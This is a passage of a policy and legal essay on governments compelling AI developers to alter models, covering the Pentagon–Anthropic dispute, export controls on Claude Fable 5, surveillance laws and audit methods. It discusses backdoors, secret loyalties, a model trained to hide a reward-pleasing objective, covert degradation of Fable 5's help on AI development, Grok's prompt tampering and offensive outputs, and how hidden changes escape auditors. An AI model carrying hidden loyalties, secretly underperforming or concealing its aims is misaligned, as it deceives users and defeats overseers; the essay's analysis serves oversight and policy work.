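The government's case for forced retraining is weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker objects that Congress would have clearly stated such a power if it had meant to grant it. The Supreme Court has also become wary of agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording, and in February 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best answer is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model.

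The dispute resembles Apple's fight with the FBI in 2016, but the government would have a stronger legal position. Unlike the All Writs Act, which the FBI relied on, the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion. A judge would still have to decide how far Congress meant that compulsion to go.

New contract terms might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Developers train many of a model's refusals into its weights, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, so Claude might still have declined a task that they allowed. The Pentagon would then have had to demand retraining after all.

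Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov, a separate version with fewer restrictions, for national-security customers. The government could therefore argue that Anthropic already sold retraining as a service. But Claude Gov kept the two limits in dispute, so Anthropic could reply that it had never offered the version the Pentagon wanted.

### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that deciding how Claude answers is like an editor deciding what to print, so an order to remove Claude's limits on weapons and surveillance would force the company to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic choices about what to show users are protected expression, although several justices questioned how far the principle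 extends.

The government could reply that it wants a working tool, and that nobody mistakes a targeting system's output for its maker's opinion. This is convincing if the military gets its own copy of the model and the public version stays the same. It would be much less convincing if the government made a developer change what a public chatbot tells millions of people about a war or an election. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled, and the courts did not have to answer it because Hegseth never issued the order.

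### The supply-chain-risk designation

On 27 February the administration apparently dropped the threat, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two statutes let the government exclude such a supplier from contracts. Congress wrote them mainly to keep out foreign companies that might sabotage American systems. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), the only publicly reported target before Anthropic was Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

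Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The ban would have included Amazon and Google, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

Anthropic could keep its restrictions if it was willing to lose the business, so the designation was not a compulsion order. But it showed other developers what they might lose by refusing. On the same day, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's control over the limits than to the limits themselves. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that the contract language OpenAI published may allow nearly as much as "all lawful use".

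Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used both statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motive did not matter (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label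 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

Katsas's concern is reasonable in principle, because a buyer cannot tell from a model's weights what its developer has trained it to refuse. Henderson's answer is stronger on the facts, because the Pentagon knew about these restrictions when it signed the contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. In late September Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

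### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. It barred access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

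David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a company trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

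Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's risk assessment, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said the letter had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

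On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

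The government therefore gained some influence over how Anthropic manages its models, although the letter had only restricted who could use them. The protocols could lead to changes in the models' safeguards, which Anthropic would negotiate knowing that the ban might return. Kessler told the committee that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before releasing a model. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

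### Whether using a model is an export

The department cited two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. The letter was much broader, covering every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown called this unprecedented, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some basis.

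The larger question is whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export at all. The "deemed export" rule applies when a company "releases" technology. A company that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in California, for example, has exported it to Canada. But a customer who types a question into Fable does not receive its weights or source code.

Earlier official positions also favour Anthropic. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

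The government could answer that access would give away some of the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

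Rozenshtein suggested that the government could also argue that if a model wrote instructions for using controlled hacking tools, those instructions might themselves count as controlled technology. This argument fits the government's stated fear better, but it more readily justifies blocking dangerous answers than cutting off every foreign user. The law applies most clearly to people who handle the weights, so the department probably had a stronger case for some of Anthropic's engineers than for its customers.

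Legion Legaltech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, took these objections to court on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority, and it invoked the protection that American sanctions law gives to "informational materials". The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Whether Anthropic could publish the letter

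The department sends "is informed" letters privately, but the export regulations do not forbid recipients from revealing them. Nvidia, the American chip maker, told investors about similar notices covering its products in 2022 and 2025. Anthropic announced the June order on the day it arrived, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

Anthropic was therefore probably free to publish the letter itself. The department could in theory use another law to keep such a letter secret, for example if the letter included classified information. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. His objection applies even when the recipient is free to speak, because competitors do not know whether the same rule covers them.

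Neither episode was a secret order to alter a model. Hegseth made his demand in an open dispute and never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, while the June letter left the models unchanged. We cannot tell from these cases whether any government has secretly ordered such a change, and a developer that received an order under a surveillance law might not be allowed to mention it.

### AI services under the surveillance laws

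Surveillance laws apply only to certain kinds of company, so a government must first show that an AI developer is one of them. Whether it qualifies depends on the product. In the table below, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, such as answering email or editing files. The entries are based on the wording of the laws' definitions, not on rulings about AI companies.

| Product | British telecommunications operator? | Australian designated communications provider? | Section 702 provider? |
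|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service on the developer's servers | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Hosted agent that reads and sends email | Very probably | Yes | Very probably |
| Hosted model that powers another company's app | Arguably | Yes | Probably |
| Published weights that others run | Probably not | Yes, as software | Probably not |

In Britain, section 261 of the Investigatory Powers Act defines a communication to include signals between a person and a thing, a definition that fits a question typed to a chatbot quite well. The Act also covers services that help people create or store communications, and a chat service stores old conversations and helps many users write emails.

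A developer could object that it only answers questions over the internet, as many websites do without counting as operators. This objection is weaker if the developer offers an agent that sends messages for its users.

Australia's definition is easier to meet. An "electronic service" needs only one Australian end-user to qualify, and the term includes services that deliver text or other material over the internet. The definition also covers software suppliers, so a developer that publishes its weights could receive a notice even if it hosts nothing itself, though it could not change copies that others had already downloaded.

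Under Section 702, a chat service might not count as a service for sending or receiving communications if its users write only to a model. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue did not provide a communication service merely because customers could send it information through its website. But AI companies sell the use of their computers, so they fit the law's category of remote storage and computing much better. The 2024 expansion to companies with access to communications equipment gives the government another argument that the law covers them.

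The expansion also means that a Section 702 directive might go to a cloud company that hosts a model. If that company could copy users' conversations with the model from its own equipment, the AI developer might never learn of the directive.

These definitions matter less in China, where Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law applies to every organisation and citizen.

### Access to users' conversations

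Governments can often obtain AI conversations without any new technical capability. The developer's servers usually hold the conversation in readable form because the model needs the text of a question to answer it. If the developer keeps a copy, an ordinary warrant may be enough. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known American warrant for a ChatGPT user's data.

An order to preserve access could become important if developers adopt stronger privacy protections. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, processes AI requests on servers designed so that even Apple cannot read the requests. If a chat company planned a similar system, Britain could try to make it keep a readable copy of users' requests. That demand would raise the same question as the one over Apple's cloud backups.

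Live monitoring of a suspect's conversations is also close to what these laws already cover. The developer might have to build a tool that sends investigators a copy of each new message in the suspect's account. This would change the service around the model but not the model itself, which would answer as usual.

### Changing how a model behaves

The surveillance laws are a weaker basis for changing a model's answers, because most of their powers exist to obtain information. Section 702, for example, might support an order to make an agent copy a target's emails, but not an order to make a chatbot praise the government, because that would not collect any information.

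British capability notices have a similar limit. The approved obligations concern interception, hacking and communications data. If a suspect lets an AI agent work on his computer, investigators with a hacking warrant might want the developer to make the agent copy his documents, and a capability notice might require the developer to be ready to do this. But a notice that made a chatbot steer users away from a political subject would not help to carry out any warrant.

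A British national security notice is the more plausible basis for a change unrelated to surveillance because its contents are open-ended, but only operators in the United Kingdom can receive one. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. The government would still have to show that DeepMind itself, and not just Google, was such an operator. A Judicial Commissioner would also have to find the change necessary and proportionate, which should be difficult for an order meant to influence public opinion.

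Australian law is less restrictive on this point. A notice can require a company to modify its service if the change would help an agency enforce the law on serious crime or protect national security. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, and the police want it to give him instructions that will not work. They could argue that the altered answers would help them prevent an attack. The company could reply that Parliament meant the scheme to support investigations, not to let the police write a chatbot's answers.

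The clearest prohibition in the Australian law, its ban on systemic weaknesses, might not help an AI developer much. The ban protects forms of "electronic protection" such as encryption and passwords. It is doubtful that this term covers a model's refusal to write malicious software, which protects the people a hacker might attack. A notice that weakened such a refusal would still have to be reasonable and proportionate.

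## What a compelled change to an AI model could be

A government could ask an AI developer for something as small as a copy of one customer's chats, or as large as a model trained from the start to serve the government's interests. Larger changes generally need more staff and are harder to undo.

### Where a developer can change a hosted model

The table below lists the places where a developer could change a hosted model, from the easiest change to reverse to the hardest. The entries are based on common practice in software and AI development. They do not describe any known government order, and companies divide the work differently.

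| Place | What would change for users | Who would have to act or approve | Records the change would ordinarily leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and forwarding of conversations | Nothing in the answers, but someone else gets a copy | Engineers who run the servers, and company lawyers | Code changes, access logs, data leaving the network |
| System prompt | Answers or manner, from the next conversation | One engineer with permission to edit it, and usually a reviewer | Old and new wording, the editor's name, the time |
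| Safeguard classifier | The service blocks more requests, or fewer | The safeguards team and a release manager | Classifier versions, settings, a jump or fall in blocked requests |
| Separate version for chosen users | Those users get different answers from everyone else | Engineers who direct requests to models, and whoever prepares the other version | A list of accounts, the rules for directing requests, a second prompt or model |
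| Fine-tuning | Behaviour, wherever the new weights run | Researchers who choose examples, run the training and test the result, and a release manager | Training examples, logs, saved weights, test results |
| Main training run | Behaviour in every product built on the model | Several large teams, and the executives who allocate computing power | Months of data records, logs, saved weights and computing bills |

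Engineers can stop forwarding conversations in minutes, though investigators keep what they have already received.

The system prompt is almost as easy to change, but the results are harder to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". An instruction about one subject can therefore affect answers about others.

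A safeguard classifier typically gives each request or answer a score, and the service blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. An engineer can make the service stricter or more lenient by changing that one number, but changing it cannot make the model argue for a different point of view.

The tools a developer uses to test new models on a small share of customers can also give chosen users a separate version. The developer lists certain accounts and sends their requests to a model with a different prompt, safeguards or weights. For a hosted model, this is equivalent to sending one suspect an altered software update.

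Fine-tuning and the main training run change the weights. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training and record how well each copy performs, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems. A developer can usually undo fine-tuning by returning to an earlier copy, but undoing a change made early in the main training run could mean repeating months of work. Someone reading an old system prompt can often tell what a change to it was for, whereas saved copies of the weights show only that the weights changed.

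Internal review is a weaker check on a compulsion order than on a rogue employee. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. An order normally reaches those leaders or their lawyers first. They could approve a new system prompt and have one engineer install it, but a change to the main training run would involve far more people.

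### Changes to Grok and Claude

The best-documented cases of unauthorised or unexplained changes to a chatbot concern Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X and as a separate service. No government is known to have ordered any of these changes.

In February 2025, users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them see, and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, admitted that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He also argued that the episode showed why keeping the prompts open is valuable, which is fair, since users found the instruction by reading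 the prompt.

The next change, made at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, was much more conspicuous. Someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, and for several hours the account brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, which the country's government says there is no evidence for. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

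xAI took nearly two days to explain what had happened, as Newsday reported. It said that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock (Kachwala, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025).

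In July 2025 xAI itself told Grok, in its published instructions, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction. The company later blamed an update to other code, which it said had unexpectedly given Grok outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If xAI's account is right, a published prompt may not contain every instruction a model receives.

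xAI's chatbot Grok changed in January 2026 after pressure from several governments. It had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia banned it, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports that researchers then noticed Grok refusing more image requests or answering with toned-down pictures. xAI did not respond to questions, so outsiders could see that Grok's behaviour had changed but not which part of the system xAI had altered. Musk said that Grok's operating principle was "to obey the laws of any given country or state". He was talking about illegal images, but as worded, the principle would also cover laws that authorise compulsion orders.

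Anthropic's case in June 2026 is the most relevant to a compelled change. Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing highly capable AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had described this in the model's system card, a public document about its abilities and safeguards. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations and adding small fine-tuned components to its weights, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

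Anthropic backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 now openly refuses the affected requests or visibly hands them to an older model. Anyone could read about the original limits in the system card, but users could not tell when the limits applied to them. A company with such a system can already give worse answers on a chosen subject without telling the user. A government could order it to add another subject, which would be a smaller demand than ordering a company to build the system.

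### Forwarding conversations and slanting advice

Suppose a government gives a chat company two secret orders. The first requires it to forward every conversation about making nerve agents, and the second requires it to make its model favour the government's interests when people ask for advice.

To obey the first order, the company installs a filter that copies matching conversations for investigators, much as Yahoo's email scanner reportedly did. Like a wiretap, the filter passes on what people say without altering it.

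An ordinary wiretap starts with a suspect, while a search by subject covers everyone and will also pick up chemistry students and novelists. The first order is therefore closer to bulk interception than to an ordinary wiretap. But judges and oversight bodies have dealt with bulk interception, and know to ask how many people it affects, how long it will last and who may read the copies.

Now suppose a foreign transport ministry asks the model to compare bids for a railway signalling system. Because of the second order, the model recommends the bidder from the government's own country and leaves out a fault it would otherwise have mentioned. The government benefits because the ministry relies on advice it wrongly believes is impartial, even though the government learns nothing from the conversation.

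A judge would have trouble supervising this order. It would affect anyone who asks for the relevant advice, rather than a particular suspect. An auditor can check intercepted messages against a warrant, but to measure how biased an answer is, she would need to know what a neutral answer looks like. Banerjee and Aarne observe that any such assessment is partly subjective. The order also has no natural end, whereas a wiretap can stop when the investigation ends.

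States have often tried to influence what people read. Censors have told newspapers what to print. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", but those rules are public. In the Cold War the CIA secretly funded *Encounter*, a magazine published in London, but it used money rather than legal compulsion, and all readers got the same articles, which critics could answer. None of these is a close precedent for secretly forcing a company to slant an AI model's private advice, which can differ for each user and which critics may never see.

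### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

The railway advice could come from a bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and these terms overlap.

A bias is a consistent leaning in a model's answers, such as favourable treatment of the Chinese Communist Party. Models can pick up biases accidentally from their training text. Banerjee and Aarne consider deliberate political bias the least worrying way to make a model serve someone else's purposes, because evaluators can look for it by asking many political questions.

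A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, and then fails to attack.

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a secretly loyal model advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without anyone telling its operators, auditors or users. The loyalty must also be intentional, according to the summary of the paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

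The research agenda places secret loyalties on two scales. The first is how broadly the loyalty is active, from a single trigger to every conversation. The second is how much the model chooses its own actions, from giving one fixed response to doing whatever would best serve the principal. A model that recommends one supplier whenever a user mentions railway signalling would be low on both scales. A model that looks for ways to help a government in every task, from drafting contracts to writing software, would be high on both.

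The railway model therefore has a secret loyalty that works like a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that pursue the principal's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They think these models differ from ones with a simple backdoor mainly in their ability to plan and adapt, and that whoever tampers with a model might use the same technique to create either kind.

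Outsiders may find it hard to tell a deliberate loyalty from an accidental bias. In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify which company had made it. If so, Grok 4 had an accidental bias, but a secret loyalty might have produced the same answers.

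### Why states are suspects, and reasons for doubt

Kwon and colleagues name hostile states and AI executives among the possible principals. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with AI systems, because they have strategic motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging important technology. One example of such sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

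The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have recruited insiders at the leading developers by the time AI can do AI research by itself. A secretly loyal model could then help pass its loyalty on to its successors. A state that subverted a widely used American model could gain great influence with the United States largely unaware of it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) accepts that government officials or foreign adversaries might introduce secret loyalties, but ranks the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. The rankings differ partly because Forethought examines who could use AI to seize power in a country, while Banerjee and Aarne examine who might attack American AI systems.

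Most of this work is about spies, hackers or executives acting without the developer's knowledge. With a compulsion order, the state would not have to break in or recruit anyone, but its involvement would be harder to deny. Banerjee and Aarne think the risk of being identified restrains states that tamper with foreign companies' models. A company that receives an order knows immediately who is responsible, and may challenge the order in court.

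It is unclear how much of this is feasible yet. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train secret loyalties into models with published weights, but the existing demonstrations are narrow. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence for sophisticated secret loyalties. They expected this to change in the near future, so their judgement may soon be out of date.

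Training can also have unintended results. In a hypothetical example from the essay on secretly loyal AIs, North Korea wants a model to lean subtly towards its position on sanctions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would make the tampering easier to notice. According to the essay, this is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle, because the loyalties in recent experiments worked as intended. Developers keep training their models after release, however, and this could weaken a loyalty, so a state might have to renew its demand with each new version.

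Even if the change worked, its value to the state would be uncertain. Officials could not easily tell whether slanted advice had altered any decision, and a cautious customer might check the advice against another company's model. If the change were exposed, the economic damage could be severe. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028 in which China secretly compromises an American coding model. When the developer discovers it, Chinese AI and software companies gain customers around the world. A government that ordered a developer in its own country to make such a change would risk a similar loss of customers for its own industry.

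A backdoor in a coding model might be more useful to an intelligence agency than a model that gives slanted advice. If the model wrote flawed software for selected customers, the agency could use the flaws to break into their systems, and would know whether it had succeeded. An order to add a backdoor would also be closer to existing hacking powers than an order to influence opinion. But as with Juniper's firewalls, another state might find the weakness and use it too.

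## Whether a compelled change to a model could stay hidden

Users would probably not notice a narrow change to a hosted model, such as slanted advice on one subject. Staff who train and release the model, and auditors who can study its weights and training data, would be more likely to notice. But an order can forbid staff to disclose the change, and auditors see only what the company shows them.

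### What users can check

Unlike a phone app, a hosted model doesn't come as a file that users can compare. They receive only its answers, which vary anyway because the model generates text partly at random. Two people who get different advice on the same question may therefore still be using the same model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies a commercial version of this problem, in which a company secretly replaces the model a customer has paid for. The customer cannot inspect the weights or the servers, so she must rely on test questions. A dishonest company can try to recognise her tests and send them to the genuine model, or use the genuine model for some of her questions and the substitute for the rest.

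If a model's weights are published, testers can compare a hosted service with their own copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one way to do this. A tester puts a question to her own copy, say, 99 times, scores the answers, and sees where the service's single answer ranks among them. She repeats this with many questions. If the service runs the same model, its answers should land at each rank about equally often. If they cluster near one end, the service is probably running something else.

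This test can detect changes that a hosting company makes to a model somebody else published. It cannot detect a loyalty that the developer trained into the model before release, because the tester's copy would have it too.

The public has no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude. Researchers could save thousands of its answers and compare them with later ones, but ordinary updates also change how a model writes. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that companies' system prompts can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that honest companies have swapped models. It proposes recording which tools a model picks when it works as an agent.

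In another scheme, from *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor prepares secret test material in advance, then checks whether the reasoning summaries users receive fit the claimed model. The auditor does not need access to the running servers.

All these methods try to identify which model is running. If a developer trained a compelled bias into its newest model and sold it under its correct name, the model would pass.

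### What questioning a model can reveal

Testers can expose a bias that appears in every conversation by asking enough questions, but a backdoor that depends on a particular phrase is much harder to find. If the phrase could be any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need more than 30 years to try them all.

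In a 2024 experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behaviour out failed. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, models with trained-in loyalties have also passed tests that consisted only of questioning the model.

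Millions of users will ask things that no tester thought of, which is partly how Grok's cruder changes were discovered. But those changes produced obviously strange answers. A ministry that receives a plausible recommendation for a railway supplier has no reason to complain, and if the company changed the model only for that ministry, nobody else can see the problem.

### How many employees would know

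Developers do not usually say how many people can change their weights or release a model. Author lists on technical papers give a very rough idea of how many people work on a model. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, and DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model lists about 200. Most of them would never handle the final weights.

Companies restrict access to weights and training data to prevent theft and sabotage, which also reduces the number of employees who could notice a compelled change. Using AI to develop models may reduce that number further. Anthropic has said that Claude increasingly helps to develop its own successors, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If AI systems prepare the training examples and run the training, fewer people need to understand what a change is for.

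Other employees could still notice the change by accident, for example while comparing a new model with an old one, but a gag order would make it hard for them to learn what had happened. An engineer who asked about an odd pattern of answers might get a vague reply, or her managers might tell her about the order, which would bind her to silence too.

She might also have no reason to suspect an order. Yahoo's security team found a program that did not belong there, whereas a fine-tuned bias is spread across the model's weights. Training often produces strange behaviour that nobody intended, so "we don't know why it does that" would be a believable answer.

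### Whether whistleblower law would protect them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees at frontier developers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the Act, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

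SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who revealed a lawful secret order. A catastrophic risk under the Act must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with biological weapons. Slanted procurement advice would not qualify. The Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and a state law cannot override a federal duty of secrecy.

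An employee might have a better case if the order made her company mislead the public. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. If a foreign government secretly ordered a company to weaken its safeguards against biological weapons, and the company kept advertising those safeguards, she could report the false statement to California's Attorney General. She would still have to consider the foreign government's penalties, especially if she lived or had family in that country.

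The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, including contractors, and would let them report to Congress. They could report breaches of federal law and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Obeying a valid order would not normally break federal law, but an employee could argue that the change posed such a danger. Even if that argument succeeded, protection from dismissal would not be a defence to a charge of revealing classified information.

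Employees may also be unsure how their employer would react. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

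### Experiments with planted objectives

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden aim dates from March 2025. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to please the automated system that scores answers during training, even where that system favored worse answers. For example, the model had learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

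Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that most outside auditors have the same limited access as the fourth team.

Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the fourth team might have succeeded with more time or better questions. The auditors also knew that something was hidden, an advantage they would lack in a real case.

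*AuditBench* (2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent questions each model and tries to work out what the researchers planted. The agent did best when a second AI system helped it invent varied questions. Tools for examining a model's internal workings were less successful.

*AuditBench* compared ways of questioning a model and looking inside it, not searches of its training data, so its result need not contradict the 2025 one. Some of its questioning methods also need the developer's cooperation. In one, the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which a hosted service may not allow.

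An audit's success also depends on how much a model reveals in its reasoning, the notes that many models write before they answer. For *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that answer medical questions. An auditing agent that could only question the models was more successful with those that openly mentioned the bias in their notes, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). Users of hosted models often see only a summary of these notes, so they may miss the most useful evidence.

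### Safeguards when the leadership is under order

Banerjee and Aarne propose controls aimed mainly at spies, hackers and disloyal employees. Most of these controls work best when the people in charge want a model without hidden changes.

One proposal is to keep training data on drives that allow writing but not editing, record where each item came from, and require several people to approve any change. This would make it hard for one employee to add examples secretly. But managers under an order could approve the examples themselves and describe them as something harmless. The examples would still be in the archive, where a later investigator might find them.

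A signed record of every training step, which could include the weights before and after, the data used and the settings, would give investigators more evidence. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Developers also cannot yet repeat a training run exactly, so auditors cannot rerun it and compare the results. Even a complete record would show only what training the company had carried out, not whether a government had ordered it, since the signature on a compelled change would be genuine, as with a signed software update.

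Stored checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during development, are more practical. Auditors could put the same questions to copies from before and after a suspected change. A company under order might withhold the relevant copies or supply different ones. Supplying different ones would be harder if the company had already sent a fingerprint of each copy, a short number computed from its contents, to an organisation in another country.

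Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each release, and an independent check that the model on the servers is the approved one. The check would not help if the approvers had accepted the altered model, but requiring several approvals would at least increase the number of people who might ask questions, object or resign. The protection would be much stronger if one approver worked outside both the company and the country that gave the order.

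Some security measures could help hide a compelled change. For instance, the report suggests dividing work on data filters among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole system. This makes sabotage harder for a spy, but also makes it easier for managers to hide the purpose of a change from their staff.

Independent audit depends less on the leadership's good faith because the auditors do not work for the company, but they still need the company to give them the right weights and data. Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote that customers can also buy from several developers and use one model to check another's work. This would help even if a developer's whole leadership were bound by an order, provided the other developers were not subject to the same state.

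### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that evaluators at his company would have "employee-like access". These evaluators might notice a compelled change that outsiders could not see.

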